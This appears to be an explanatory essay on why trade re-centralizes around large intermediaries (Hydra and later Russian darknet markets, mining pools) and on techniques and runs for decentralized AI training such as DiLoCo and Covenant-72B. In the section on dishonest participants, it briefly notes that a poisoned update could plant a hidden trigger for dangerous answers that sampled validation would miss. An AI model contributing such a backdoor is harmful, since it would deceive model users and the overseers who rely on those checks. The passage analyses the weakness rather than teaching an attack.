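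The European Union's main crypto regulation has applied in full since December 2024, and the last transition period for companies without a license ended in July 2026. The regulation excludes services that are fully decentralized and have no intermediary. An exchange could therefore avoid the cost of a license by giving up control of its service, even if nobody had threatened to shut it down. But the regulation doesn't define "fully decentralized", so a company that runs a popular website for a decentralized exchange can't be sure whether it needs a license.

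## Why activity gathers again around large intermediaries

After crackdowns scattered the audience for pirated films and the customers of darknet markets, much of the activity gathered again at a few large sites. This re-centralization happens because a large intermediary can do several things better than a small one, whether or not the trade is legal.

### What a large market does better

Buyers and sellers attract each other. Suppose one seller in 200 offers an unusual product. On a market with 100 sellers, there is a 61 percent chance that nobody sells it. With 1,000 sellers, that chance is below 1 percent, and a buyer can expect about five offers to compare. Buyers therefore prefer the larger market, and sellers follow them, which makes it larger still. Economists call this a network effect. Hydra Market, the Russian-language darknet market, seems to have grown this way. Journalists and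 health activists interviewed for *Hydra* (Goonetilleke, Knorre and Kuriksha, 2022) said the market spread quickly in a city once customers learned they could always find drugs near home.

A large market also spreads its fixed costs over more sales. If a site costs $1 million a year to program, host and defend against hackers, that is $100 per sale at 10,000 sales a year and $1 at a million. Illegality raises these costs, because programmers want extra pay for the risk and hosting is more expensive. Size may therefore matter even more for an illegal market than for a legal one.

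Sellers who move to a new market can lose their reputation. Eschenbaum and Liebert (2022), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, studied drug sellers who had to start again with no ratings after the Evolution market disappeared. Their prices fell by up to 9 percent on average and took about three months to recover. A seller who took in $5,000 a week would lose up to $450 a week at first, an unwelcome but manageable loss. Some sellers may lose nothing. Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie (2025), in *Reputational Returns in Online Illegal Drug Trade*, cite a review in which about 41 percent of studies found that a good reputation had no effect on prices or a negative one.

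Finally, strangers need someone to hold the money and settle disputes, but that person might steal it. Suppose a market takes a 5 percent commission and holds each payment in escrow for two weeks. Its operator could steal two weeks' sales, which would take 40 weeks to earn in commission. Ignoring running costs, an operator who expects to last longer than 40 weeks does better by staying honest. The size of the market doesn't affect this calculation, but the risk of a police raid does. If a crackdown makes operators expect to be shut down sooner, they have more reason to steal, and buyers have more reason to avoid escrow.

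Some buyers avoid large markets. Ormsby, who writes about the dark web, told README's *Criminals robbing criminals* that buyers were dealing directly with vendors they had known for a long time, whom they trusted more than new markets. *Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces* (Nadini, Bracci and colleagues, 2021) examined this kind of direct trade. Such trade is decentralized, but people who have never dealt with each other still need somewhere to meet. Hydra Market's operators evidently worried about losing established customers this way, since they fined sellers up to 2 bitcoins for trying to deal with buyers elsewhere and rewarded buyers who reported such attempts.

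### Why Bitcoin miners join pools

Even a system designed to have no center can acquire large intermediaries. Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to add the next block of payments to the blockchain, and the winner collects a reward. The network adds a block about every 10 minutes, so a miner with a millionth of the network's computing power would win about once every 19 years. Most miners therefore join a pool, whose members combine their computing power and share the rewards.

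A Bitcoin mining pool with 0.1 percent of the network's computing power would win a block about once a week, while a pool with 20 percent would win about 29 a day. The larger pool can offer miners a steadier income, so it attracts more of them. A handful of pools have long produced most of the blocks. In 2014 one of them, GHash.IO, briefly reached about half of the network's computing power, enough to threaten the system's security.

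The concentration of mining in large pools did not require a crackdown on individual miners. A pool's operator usually chooses which payments go into its blocks, so a government could order the operator to leave some out. Miners can limit the operator's power because they own their machines and can switch pools in minutes. Many left GHash.IO when it grew too large.

### Why illegal businesses usually stay small

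In *Disorganized Crime* (1983), a study of illegal betting and loan-sharking in New York, the economist Peter Reuter argued that enforcement tends to keep illegal businesses small. Their owners can't go to court over a broken contract, and the police may seize their assets at any time. It is hard for them to borrow money to expand because lenders have no audited accounts to inspect and no legal way to recover a debt. Advertising attracts attention, and so does supervising staff in distant cities.

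Employees are a particular problem for an owner because each one is a potential witness. If each has a 5 percent chance of talking to the police in a given year, the chance that at least one talks is 23 percent with five employees and 92 percent with 50.

A darknet market can avoid most of these limits. Its operator doesn't need to own any drugs or know the vendors' real names, so an arrested vendor has little to reveal. Ratings and escrow partly replace a court, software partly replaces a supervisor, and commissions fund growth. The operator still needs a few programmers and moderators, but far fewer people than a drug business with the same sales.

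The vendors remain much closer to Reuter's description. More than 4,500 shops were active on Hydra Market in April 2020, and the largest had only 2 percent of the retail trade, measured by the value of its listings. Goonetilleke and colleagues calculated a concentration index of 0.004 for the shops, or 40 on the 10,000-point scale used for German streaming sites. The true figure may be higher, since one person could have owned several shops. Thousands of small sellers depended on one large intermediary. Enforcement may strengthen that dependence, because a small seller can't build a famous brand or a secure website alone.

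### How a crackdown can favor established sellers

Operation Bayonet, in which Dutch police secretly ran the Hansa market, suggests another way enforcement can concentrate trade. Chua measured trust on Dream Market, where many sellers went afterward, by the return on reputation, or how much a seller gains from a better reputation. Buyers who trust a market may take a chance on an unknown seller to save a few dollars, but if they fear fraud or a police trap, they will favor a seller with a long record. A higher return on reputation is therefore a sign of lower trust.

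By this measure, trust fell significantly only after the Hansa stage. AlphaBay's closure had already sent many unfamiliar sellers to Dream Market, so their arrival is a less likely explanation for the drop.

A fall in trust can help established vendors even if it reduces total sales. Suppose an established vendor makes 60 sales a week and newcomers make 40. After a police operation, total sales fall to 90, but the established vendor's share rises to 80 percent. It now makes 72 sales a week, and the newcomers make 18. If this happens across a whole market, the police face fewer sellers with larger businesses. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni also saw signs that buyers turned to fewer sellers after Operation Onymous, but neither case shows that trade became more concentrated in the long run.

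### Hydra Market

Two Russian forums, LegalRC and WayAWay, joined forces in 2015 to promote Hydra Market. Its main rival was an older market, RAMP, which Russian police closed in September 2017. The closure left Hydra Market with no serious competitor, so the trade did not stay scattered for long. Hydra Market then protected its position by fining sellers who opened shops on rival markets.

Hydra's transactions grew from $9.4 million in 2016 to $1.37 billion in 2020, according to figures from Chainalysis and Flashpoint that the security company Duo reported. Chainalysis estimated that Hydra accounted for 75 percent of worldwide darknet market revenue in 2020. Goonetilleke and colleagues collected estimates for large Western markets such as Silk Road and AlphaBay, all of which were below $190 million a year.

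Sellers used couriers to hide packets of drugs in parks, gutters and apartment buildings, and buyers received the location after paying. This method had become more attractive after a 2014 law required the Russian post office to inspect parcels, a clear case of displacement between delivery methods. Goonetilleke and colleagues estimated that delivery made up more than half the price of a typical two-gram packet of amphetamine. Even so, they found more than 417,000 different listings for hidden packets in about a month, in towns and cities where 69 percent of Russians lived.

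The market had many of the departments of a legitimate company. Moderators settled disputes, and the market offered courses for couriers and free medical advice, and claimed to test some of the drugs. It charged sellers about $300 to open a shop, $100 a month in rent and usually a 5 percent commission. Shops with over 1,000 sales and few disputes could pay $1,000 a month for "trusted seller" status, which moved them up the search results.

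Goonetilleke and colleagues treat Hydra Market as an example of what might happen elsewhere if police left darknet markets alone. They argue that studies of displacement miss a large effect of Western shutdowns. People can still move to another market, but the shutdowns may prevent any market from becoming as big and convenient as Hydra. Letting a market grow also has benefits. Operators who expect their market to last have reason to discourage bad drugs, and Hydra banned fentanyl and weapons. Online sales may also involve less violence than street dealing.

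Russia is an imperfect guide to other countries, partly because its cash terminals made it unusually easy to buy bitcoin anonymously. Analysts at Flashpoint also theorized that Russian officials had protected Hydra in exchange for a cut of the proceeds. Any such protection had ended by December 2024, when a Russian court sentenced Stanislav Moiseyev, whom it identified as Hydra's founder, to life in prison.

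### The contest to replace it

On 5 April 2022, German police seized Hydra Market's servers and about $25 million in cryptocurrency. Buyers and sellers first turned to forums, Telegram bots and sellers' own websites. This was the most decentralized period of the Russian trade, and Chainalysis saw a major fall in activity.

Demand for a central site returned soon after the seizure of Hydra Market. Within weeks, several small markets were growing quickly, including OMG, Blacksprut, Mega and Solaris. TRM Labs' *The First Crypto War* (2023) concluded that darknet markets were thriving despite Western crackdowns. The company estimated that the new Russian markets received 24 percent more bitcoin in the five months after the seizure than Hydra had received in the five months before. Chainalysis, using similar methods, put total darknet revenue slightly below its earlier level. Both estimates depend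 on identifying the right bitcoin addresses, so it's unclear whether trade was higher or lower, but the largest fall was evidently brief.

The new markets were worse than Hydra. They attacked one another's websites, and hackers working for a newcomer called Kraken temporarily shut down Solaris. Buyers and sellers had to use several markets in case one went offline. Moderation was unreliable, and users reported more listings for packets that nobody had hidden. For a while, the seizure made the trade less convenient, though it didn't greatly reduce the amount of money involved.

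Late in 2022, when some people expected the trade to decentralize, TRM Labs' *Eight Months After Hydra Shutdown, New Russian-language Darknet Markets* predicted that this was unlikely in the short term. It expected Kraken, which presented itself as Hydra Market's successor, to draw sellers away from its rivals. That prediction has held up well. In 2024 Kraken's revenue rose 68 percent to $737 million and it overtook Mega, whose revenue fell by more than half, according to Digital Money Box's *Russia’s ‘Kraken’ Darknet Market Crypto Sales Soar 68% as Global Trade Falls*. (Kraken has no connection to the legal crypto exchange of the same name.)

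By 2025, three years after the seizure, it appeared that one operator again held most of the trade. Global Ledger's *Top 5 Russian darknet marketplaces process over $1.85B in BTC* covers January to September 2025 and names Mega, Kraken, Blacksprut, OMG and Nova. Whale Alert's *Global Ledger* (2025) puts Kraken's part at about $1.3 billion of a rounded total of $1.9 billion, or nearly 70 percent, about the same share that Abacus once had of the Western market. The totals count bitcoin that moved through the markets, so they may be larger than sales.

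### Guarantee markets on Telegram

Chinese-language fraudsters and money launderers also rely on intermediaries called guarantee markets, which hold the money for deals between strangers, much like escrow on a darknet market. When Telegram closed Huione Guarantee in May 2025, merchants moved to rivals that offered the same service. Schneier (2026), in *Telegram Hosting World’s Largest Darknet Market*, relays a Wired report that two of these markets, Tudou Guarantee and Xinbi Guarantee, had grown immense. Tudou stopped trading in its public Telegram groups in January 2026, leaving Xinbi as an alternative.

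Telegram doesn't protect group messages with end-to-end encryption, so it is a strange choice for anyone who cares mainly about secrecy. Its users seem to value a large audience and a trusted middleman more than secrecy. The launderers are more dispersed. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites a Chainalysis estimate that Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion in 2025, using nearly 1,800 active wallets. One group can control many wallets, so there are fewer groups than wallets, but a customer would still struggle to check every group without help.

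### Whether survivors are harder to reach

When activity gathers around a large intermediary again, the police have a new target. They could disrupt far more of the Russian trade by seizing Kraken today than by seizing any single market in the summer of 2022. But the new intermediary's operator may be harder to reach than the previous one's, because enforcement removes the easiest targets first.

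Suppose five markets have careful operators and five have careless ones. Police close four of the careless markets and one of the careful ones. Four of the five surviving markets then have careful operators, although nobody has changed how they work. If customers gather at the survivors, the next raid will be harder. This is selection, unlike adaptation, in which the same operators learn to hide better.

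Darknet markets' choice of currency offers some evidence on whether operators learn to avoid police or whether selection is at work, with the markets that are harder to trace surviving longer. ForkLog's *Mass Delistings Bolster Monero's Monopoly in the Darknet* reports TRM Labs' finding that nearly half of the darknet markets launched in 2025 accepted only Monero, which is much harder to trace than bitcoin. Analysts attributed this to police success in tracing other currencies. But new operators could have learned from other people's arrests. To show selection, a study would have to find that markets accepting only Monero outlasted similar markets that accepted bitcoin.

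Russian-language markets accounted for more than 97 percent of the drug sales that TRM Labs traced on the Bitcoin and TRON blockchains in 2024, according to CryptoSlate's *Russian darknet dominated crypto drug trade in 2024 with $1.65 billion transactions*. Western police can't easily arrest someone in Russia, so years of Western raids may have left the business to operators there. However, the estimate leaves out Monero, which many Western markets use. Hydra Market was also dominant well before it was seized in 2022, so the seizure did not create the Russian lead.

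The leading Russian markets are not especially well hidden. They still rely on bitcoin, and Global Ledger traced some of their money to at least 20 centralized exchanges that together hold about 130 licenses. If selection explains the markets' success, it has probably favored operators in places where the authorities tolerate them more than those with the best technical defenses. Regulators can still pressure the exchanges, even if the police can't reach the people who run the markets.

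A darknet market's lifespan is a poor measure of how hard its operator was to catch, because police methods improved over the years and many markets closed when their operators stole the money. Comparing the lifespans of earlier and later markets is therefore a weak test of whether each round of enforcement left much tougher operators. The results are also mixed. Most darknet markets last less than a year, and the longest-lived of 83 Western markets in a 2019 study cited by Goonetilleke and colleagues was the original Silk Road, at 976 days, but Dream Market and Archetyp eventually lasted about five years each.

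## How one AI model can be trained over slow connections

File sharers, drug buyers and crypto traders could decentralize partly because they had little data to send one another. A song takes up a few megabytes, and a market listing much less. The chips that train a large AI model have to exchange far more data, so developers have usually put them in one cluster. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to greatly reduce this exchange, though they make training somewhat less efficient.

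### One owner or many

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes multi-site training, which has a single owner, from decentralized training, which has many independent contributors. People often confuse the two. Kryś and colleagues call the first "distributed training", but other writers use "distributed" or "decentralized" for both. OpenAI's training of GPT-4.5 across several data centers was multi-site, because one company controlled the run and could stop it at any time.

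A company that owns all the sites can pay for fast connections between them. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by the research group Epoch AI, analyzes a hypothetical training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable. Each link would carry 6 million gigabits per second. The sites would spend about 5 seconds processing each batch of data, then about 0.22 seconds exchanging the results, even for a model with 72 trillion parameters. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

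Volunteers can't lay private cables across half a continent. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second (Mbps), 100 million times slower than the links in that plan.

Decentralized training is also a matter of degree. Kryś and colleagues point out that a network may still combine its results on a single server, or rely on one organization to assign work and monitor the machines. When they wrote in 2025, no training system had removed every central part.

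### Why ordinary training needs fast connections

In the standard method, data parallelism, each site trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data. The sites average their proposed changes after every batch, so the copies stay identical.

The slower this exchange is, the longer the chips sit idle. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, each site takes 4 seconds to process a batch. If the exchange takes 1 second, the chips are working 80 percent of the time. If it takes 60 seconds over the internet, they are working about 6 percent of the time.

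Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Suppose a home computer sends a 32-bit number for each parameter and receives one back, both at 60 Mbps:

671 billion × 32 bits × 2 ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in batches of up to 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. At 8 days per update, the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. Most home connections download faster than they upload, but even if the downloads took no time, the uploads would take more than 2,500 years.

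### DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed exchanging updates far less often. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training, and the method works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, such as 500.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved from the shared starting point, and the sites average these changes.
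4. An "outer" update applies the average change to the shared model.
5. Every site replaces its own copy with the new shared model and goes back to step 2.

If θ is the shared model and θₘ is the copy at site m after H steps, the average difference across M sites is Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ). The outer update uses Δ to calculate the new θ.

Suppose one parameter starts at 2.0, and one site moves it to 2.1 and another to 2.3. The average change is +0.2, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 2.2. DiLoCo's outer update also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, called momentum. If the parameter rose in previous rounds, it rises further this time. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly by comparison.

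Researchers tested DiLoCo with eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model that exchanged updates every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data-parallel training with the same amount of data and computing. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead did little harm. However, the largest model they tested had only 400 million parameters.

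In the example from Kryś and colleagues, exchanging every 500 steps would mean about 33 minutes of training for each minute of communication, so the chips would be busy 97 percent of the time. Epoch AI's example would need about 470 exchanges instead of 235,000, but at 8 days each, they would still take more than 10 years.

Training a very large model across data centers would take a faster connection than most homes have, even with DiLoCo. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated this for a 671-billion-parameter model in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. Ordinary training needed about 324 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy half the time. DiLoCo with an exchange every 300 steps needed 1.7 gigabits per second, almost 200 times less but still 28 times the typical home upload speed.

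### Smaller updates and better timing

Machines can also send less data in each exchange. Quantization rounds each number so that it takes up fewer bits, and a 4-bit number needs an eighth of the space of a 32-bit one. Sparsification sends only the largest changes.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used both methods to train a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. Their software divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

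The machines save the changes they don't send and add most of that amount to the next update, a technique called error feedback. Suppose a parameter should rise by 0.3 each round, but that is too small to make the top 64. In the second round the accumulated change is 0.585, which is the new 0.3 plus 95 percent of the first 0.3. After a few more rounds it may be large enough to send.

The participants spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates for every 20 minutes of training, so they lost little time to communication. In Epoch AI's example, the same compression would cut each exchange from 8 days to less than an hour and a half, so 470 exchanges would take under a month.

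That estimate is optimistic. Lidin and colleagues exchanged updates every 30 steps, not every 500, and the model might not learn as well with such heavy compression and 500 steps between exchanges. Each machine also had to download up to 20 participants' compressed updates separately, so downloads would grow as more participants joined. Epoch AI thinks developers could combine techniques like these to train much larger models, but cautions that many haven't been tested at scale or together.

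DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data sent, but the machines exchange updates for the whole model at once and sit idle while they wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a way to spread out this traffic. If the machines divide the model into 24 parts, for example, they can send one part after each step instead of all 24 parts every 24 steps, which cuts the peak load to a twenty-fourth. They also keep training while a part is in transit and merge the result a few steps later. Epoch AI says that Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers needs about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary data-parallel training.

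### Splitting the model itself

All these methods give every participant a full copy of the model, which rules out most home computers. At 16 bits per parameter, a 671-billion-parameter model takes about 1.3 terabytes, and training needs several times more memory. A good home graphics card has a few dozen gigabytes of memory. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips, even though their model was much smaller.

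The alternative, called pipeline parallelism, is to split the model across machines. A language model processes text through a series of layers, so one computer could hold the first few layers, another the next few, and so on. Each computer passes its intermediate results to the next. After the last layer, the machines send corrections back along the chain so that each can adjust its own layers.

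Large models suit this method better than small ones. Doubling the width of every layer doubles the data each machine has to send but quadruples the calculation it has to do, so a slow connection wastes a smaller share of the time. Epoch AI credits this observation to a 2023 paper on a system called SWARM. Pluralis Research, a start-up, makes the intermediate results up to 100 times smaller by restricting them to patterns that it can describe with far fewer numbers. It has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

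The drawback is that the machines depend on one another much more than in DiLoCo. They have to pass results along for every batch, and if the only computer with the tenth layer disconnects, training stops until another replaces it. A volunteer network would need spare machines for every part of the model.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

Developers usually train a model on text first, which is called pre-training, and then improve its reasoning through reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, such as math questions, and a program scores the answers. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

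Generating the attempts needs little communication because a contributor only has to send back the text and its score. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is roughly 40 kilobytes, whereas a full 32-bit update for a 671-billion-parameter model is 2.7 terabytes. Contributors can also work with a slightly outdated copy of the model, often two to five updates behind, so they don't have to wait for the newest one, though they still have to download new versions.

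Generating text also needs less memory than calculating updates. Kryś and colleagues note that one high-end Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run a 671-billion-parameter model. Such a computer is expensive, but an individual could own one.

How much of the work can move to such contributors depends on how one counts it. Kryś and colleagues write that the model may run 1,000 times to generate text for each time the software calculates a change to its parameters. In INTELLECT-2, a decentralized reinforcement-learning run, the machines that generated attempts used only about four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model, according to Epoch AI, though that is still most of the work. But reinforcement learning starts from a pre-trained model, so it can't replace pre-training, the stage that is hardest to decentralize.

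### How much efficiency is lost

Training many separate copies wastes some computing power, because each copy learns without what the others have just learned. When Douillard and colleagues went from 8 copies to 64, they used eight times as much computing power, but perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96.

Charles and colleagues measured DiLoCo's effect on model performance more systematically by comparing it with ordinary data-parallel training on the same amount of text. DiLoCo exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table shows the difference in loss, a measure of prediction error, so a positive number means DiLoCo did worse.

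| Model size (parameters) | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Performance drops as the number of copies rises, but the drop is smaller for larger models. With 10 billion parameters, two copies did slightly better than ordinary training, and four did 0.29 percent worse. A company that links a few data centers would therefore lose almost no performance. Performance might drop much more with thousands of volunteers, but the tests stopped at eight copies.

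Developers need a lot of extra computing to make up for a difference of even 1 or 2 percent in loss. Epoch AI infers from these results that a run with eight copies of the model needs 1.5 times as much computing as a run with one copy to get the same result. It extrapolates that a run with 10,000 nodes, each with its own copy, would need about 6 times as much.

That figure follows if each eightfold increase in copies multiplies the cost by 1.5. Four such increases give 8⁴ = 4,096 copies and multiply the cost by 1.5⁴, or about 5.1. Reaching 10,000 copies takes ln(10,000) ÷ ln(8) ≈ 4.43 such increases, which multiply the cost by 1.5^4.43, or about 6.0.

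This is an extrapolation from 8 copies to 10,000, and small changes in the starting figure matter. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to their results:

L ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and M the number of copies. Going from one copy to eight raises the loss by about 2.4 percent, which a model with 28 percent more parameters would offset. If the training data grows in proportion, the computing needed rises with the square of the model's size, so it is multiplied by 1.28² ≈ 1.6 instead of 1.5. Extending the formula to 10,000 copies gives a multiple of almost 9. But the formula leaves out how the penalty shrinks for larger models, so the true multiple could also be well below 6.

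The estimate depends on the number of copies of the model, not the number of computers. If 10,000 computers were divided into 100 groups that each shared one copy, there would be only 100 copies. By Epoch AI's reasoning, training would then take about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary training, plus whatever was lost in passing results between computers in each group.

### Slow, missing and dishonest machines

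The original DiLoCo assumed that all the machines were equally fast. If seven sites finish their 500 steps in half an hour and the eighth needs an hour, the seven sit idle for half the time.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, describes a method that removes most of this waiting. Each group of machines trains at its own pace and sends its results to a central synchronizer. The synchronizer can proceed once it has results from a minimum number of groups, even just one, but it waits briefly in case others are nearly ready. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more data.

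The team trained a small model on eight groups of chips from two different generations. When the synchronizer waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. When it went ahead as soon as any one group reported, that share rose to 100 percent, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. When it waited briefly, the chips stayed fully busy and the score was 37.0.

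The team also simulated a system of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a standard system that could also continue with fewer chips. The resulting models did about equally well on tests. However, the failures were simulated, and the largest model in any of the experiments had 9 billion parameters.

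Decoupled DiLoCo is much better suited to multi-site training than to a network without an owner, because its synchronizer is a choke point, as Napster's directory was. If someone switched off the synchronizer, the groups could keep training for a while, but they would have no way to combine their work.

Missing updates need not do much harm. When Douillard and colleagues randomly discarded half of all updates, perplexity became only 2.1 percent worse. Lidin and colleagues kept more participants than they needed so that others could quickly replace anyone who left. On average, about 24 participants submitted an update each round, and the system used about 17.

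Strangers may also cheat. Lidin and colleagues rewarded participants through a blockchain, which gave them a reason to copy someone else's update or submit junk. A program called a validator therefore applied a sample of the updates to the model and measured whether its predictions improved. The validator also checked whether they improved more on the participant's assigned data than on other data, as they should with an honest update but probably won't with a copied one. The system also scaled down unusually large updates so that no single participant could dominate the average.

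These checks are better at catching laziness than careful sabotage. An update could improve the model's predictions in general while teaching it to give dangerous answers to one rare phrase, and a test on a small sample of ordinary text might not reveal this. The checks also give the validator a lot of power, because it decides whose work counts. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training run without permission, but participants depended on the validator's decisions and exchanged their updates through one company's storage, Cloudflare's.

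## How large decentralized training has become

Covenant-72B, the largest decentralized training run whose results outsiders can check, finished in early 2026. It used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest centrally trained models of 2025.

### The main runs

Compute is a better measure of a run's size than parameters, because a developer can build a huge model and barely train it. A common estimate is

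FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to correct the parameters. Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

The table uses this formula for Consilience 40B, Node0 and Covenant-72B. Epoch AI gives the compute for INTELLECT-1, and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the measured compute for Pluralis-8B. The details of Node0 come from Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* and *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*.

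| Run | Date | Parameters | FLOP | Contributors | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to about 14 at once | Prime Intellect |
| INTELLECT-2 | 2025 | 32 billion | Post-training only | More than 800 machines | Prime Intellect |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 3 × 10^23 | Approved participants only | Nous Research |
| Node0 | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 2 × 10^21 | More than 1,700 graphics cards | Pluralis Research |
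| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72.7 billion | 5 × 10^23 | At least 70, about 17 at once | Covenant AI |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 330 machines | Pluralis Research |

The number of contributors to a training run is a poor guide to how much compute it uses. Node0 had about 100 times as many graphics cards as Covenant-72B had participants in a typical round, but Covenant-72B used almost 300 times as much compute. Each Covenant-72B participant contributed at least eight data-center chips, and the run lasted about three months.

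INTELLECT-2 is hard to compare with the others because it began with a finished model, QwQ-32B, and only improved its reasoning through reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-3, came from a larger run of the same kind, but the company trained it centrally, according to Epoch AI.

The newest run is also small. In September 2026, Pluralis Research trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens, using about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, to test new software.

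### The 107-billion-parameter claim

In March 2026, while Covenant-72B was in the news, the blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model eight months earlier. The company called the model the largest decentralized AI model on record.

The experiment behind the claim was much more modest. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes training on 160 chips in 20 servers, with software slowing the connections between servers to 1 gigabit per second. It mentions no outside contributors. Training lasted 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words, whereas Covenant-72B was trained on more than a trillion tokens.

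The model's final loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training. That is almost 8 percent higher and makes perplexity about 35 percent higher, though Qi and colleagues call the difference negligible. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo increased loss much less, by at most 4 percent with eight copies of the model.

The system processed 3,728 tokens per second, 357 times faster than ordinary training over the same slow connections. At that speed, training on Covenant-72B's data would take more than nine years. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method can run on a model of this size, but the model was barely trained.

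0G Labs also described the research as peer-reviewed, but it pointed to a preprint, which doesn't require peer review. The company said it had begun to retrain the model in public and would release the weights. Outsiders can't test the model's quality until the company releases them.

### Covenant-72B

INTELLECT-1 and Consilience 40B admitted only approved participants. Covenant-72B was open to anyone who could supply eight B200 chips and registered on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in tokens for AI work. A server with eight B200s costs several hundred thousand dollars, though participants could rent one instead.

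Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants over the whole run. They counted account numbers, which can pass from one owner to another, so the true number of independent participants could be higher. It could also be lower than 70, because one owner may have held several accounts.

Besides testing a sample of the updates, as described in the previous section, the validator ran quick checks on every participant, such as whether they were still active and working from the current version of the model. It also kept a running rating for each participant, as in chess, so that one lucky result would not count for too much. It accepted at most 20 updates per round, so a rejected update was not necessarily bad.

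The table compares the result with two centrally trained models of similar size and with INTELLECT-1. Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in 2023 after training it on 2 trillion tokens. K2 has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 |
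| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 |

Covenant-72B was roughly as good as the two centrally trained models and far better than earlier decentralized ones. One of those, Consilience 40B, scored 24.2 on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25. But Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU came from a short final phase of training on higher-quality text. Before that phase it scored 62.5, lower than both central models. The models also differed in their training data and methods, so these scores can't isolate the effect of decentralized training.

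The developers tested the model themselves, but they also published its weights, so anyone can repeat the tests.

Matching a model from 2023 is a low bar in 2026. Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B further, separately from the network, to make a chat version that solved 26.3 percent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The chat versions of LLaMA-2-70B and K2 solved 10.7 and 19.1 percent. But OpenAI's o1 had solved about 95 percent in 2024, and the best models of 2026 are stronger. Most of this gap probably comes from the leading companies' greater compute and better training methods, since Covenant-72B did well against centrally trained models with similar resources.

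### Whether decentralized runs are catching up

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest central ones, such as xAI's Grok 4. Decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, and frontier runs fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year, and closing it would take

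ln(1,000) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch AI says five and a half years, which would fit a gap of about 2,000-fold, so the difference is probably due to rounding. The growth rate, which Epoch AI bases on a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, is a bigger source of uncertainty. If that increase took a full five years, the growth was about 14-fold a year, and catching up would take about six and a half years.

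More recent growth looks slower than either figure. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did about 16 months earlier, or nearly fivefold growth a year. At that rate, decentralized training would never catch up. Covenant-72B also used less than twice as much compute as Consilience 40B, and the two later Pluralis runs were far smaller. At 20-fold annual growth, the record would have risen about ninefold between December 2025 and September 2026. But there are so few large runs that a single new one could return growth to the earlier trend.

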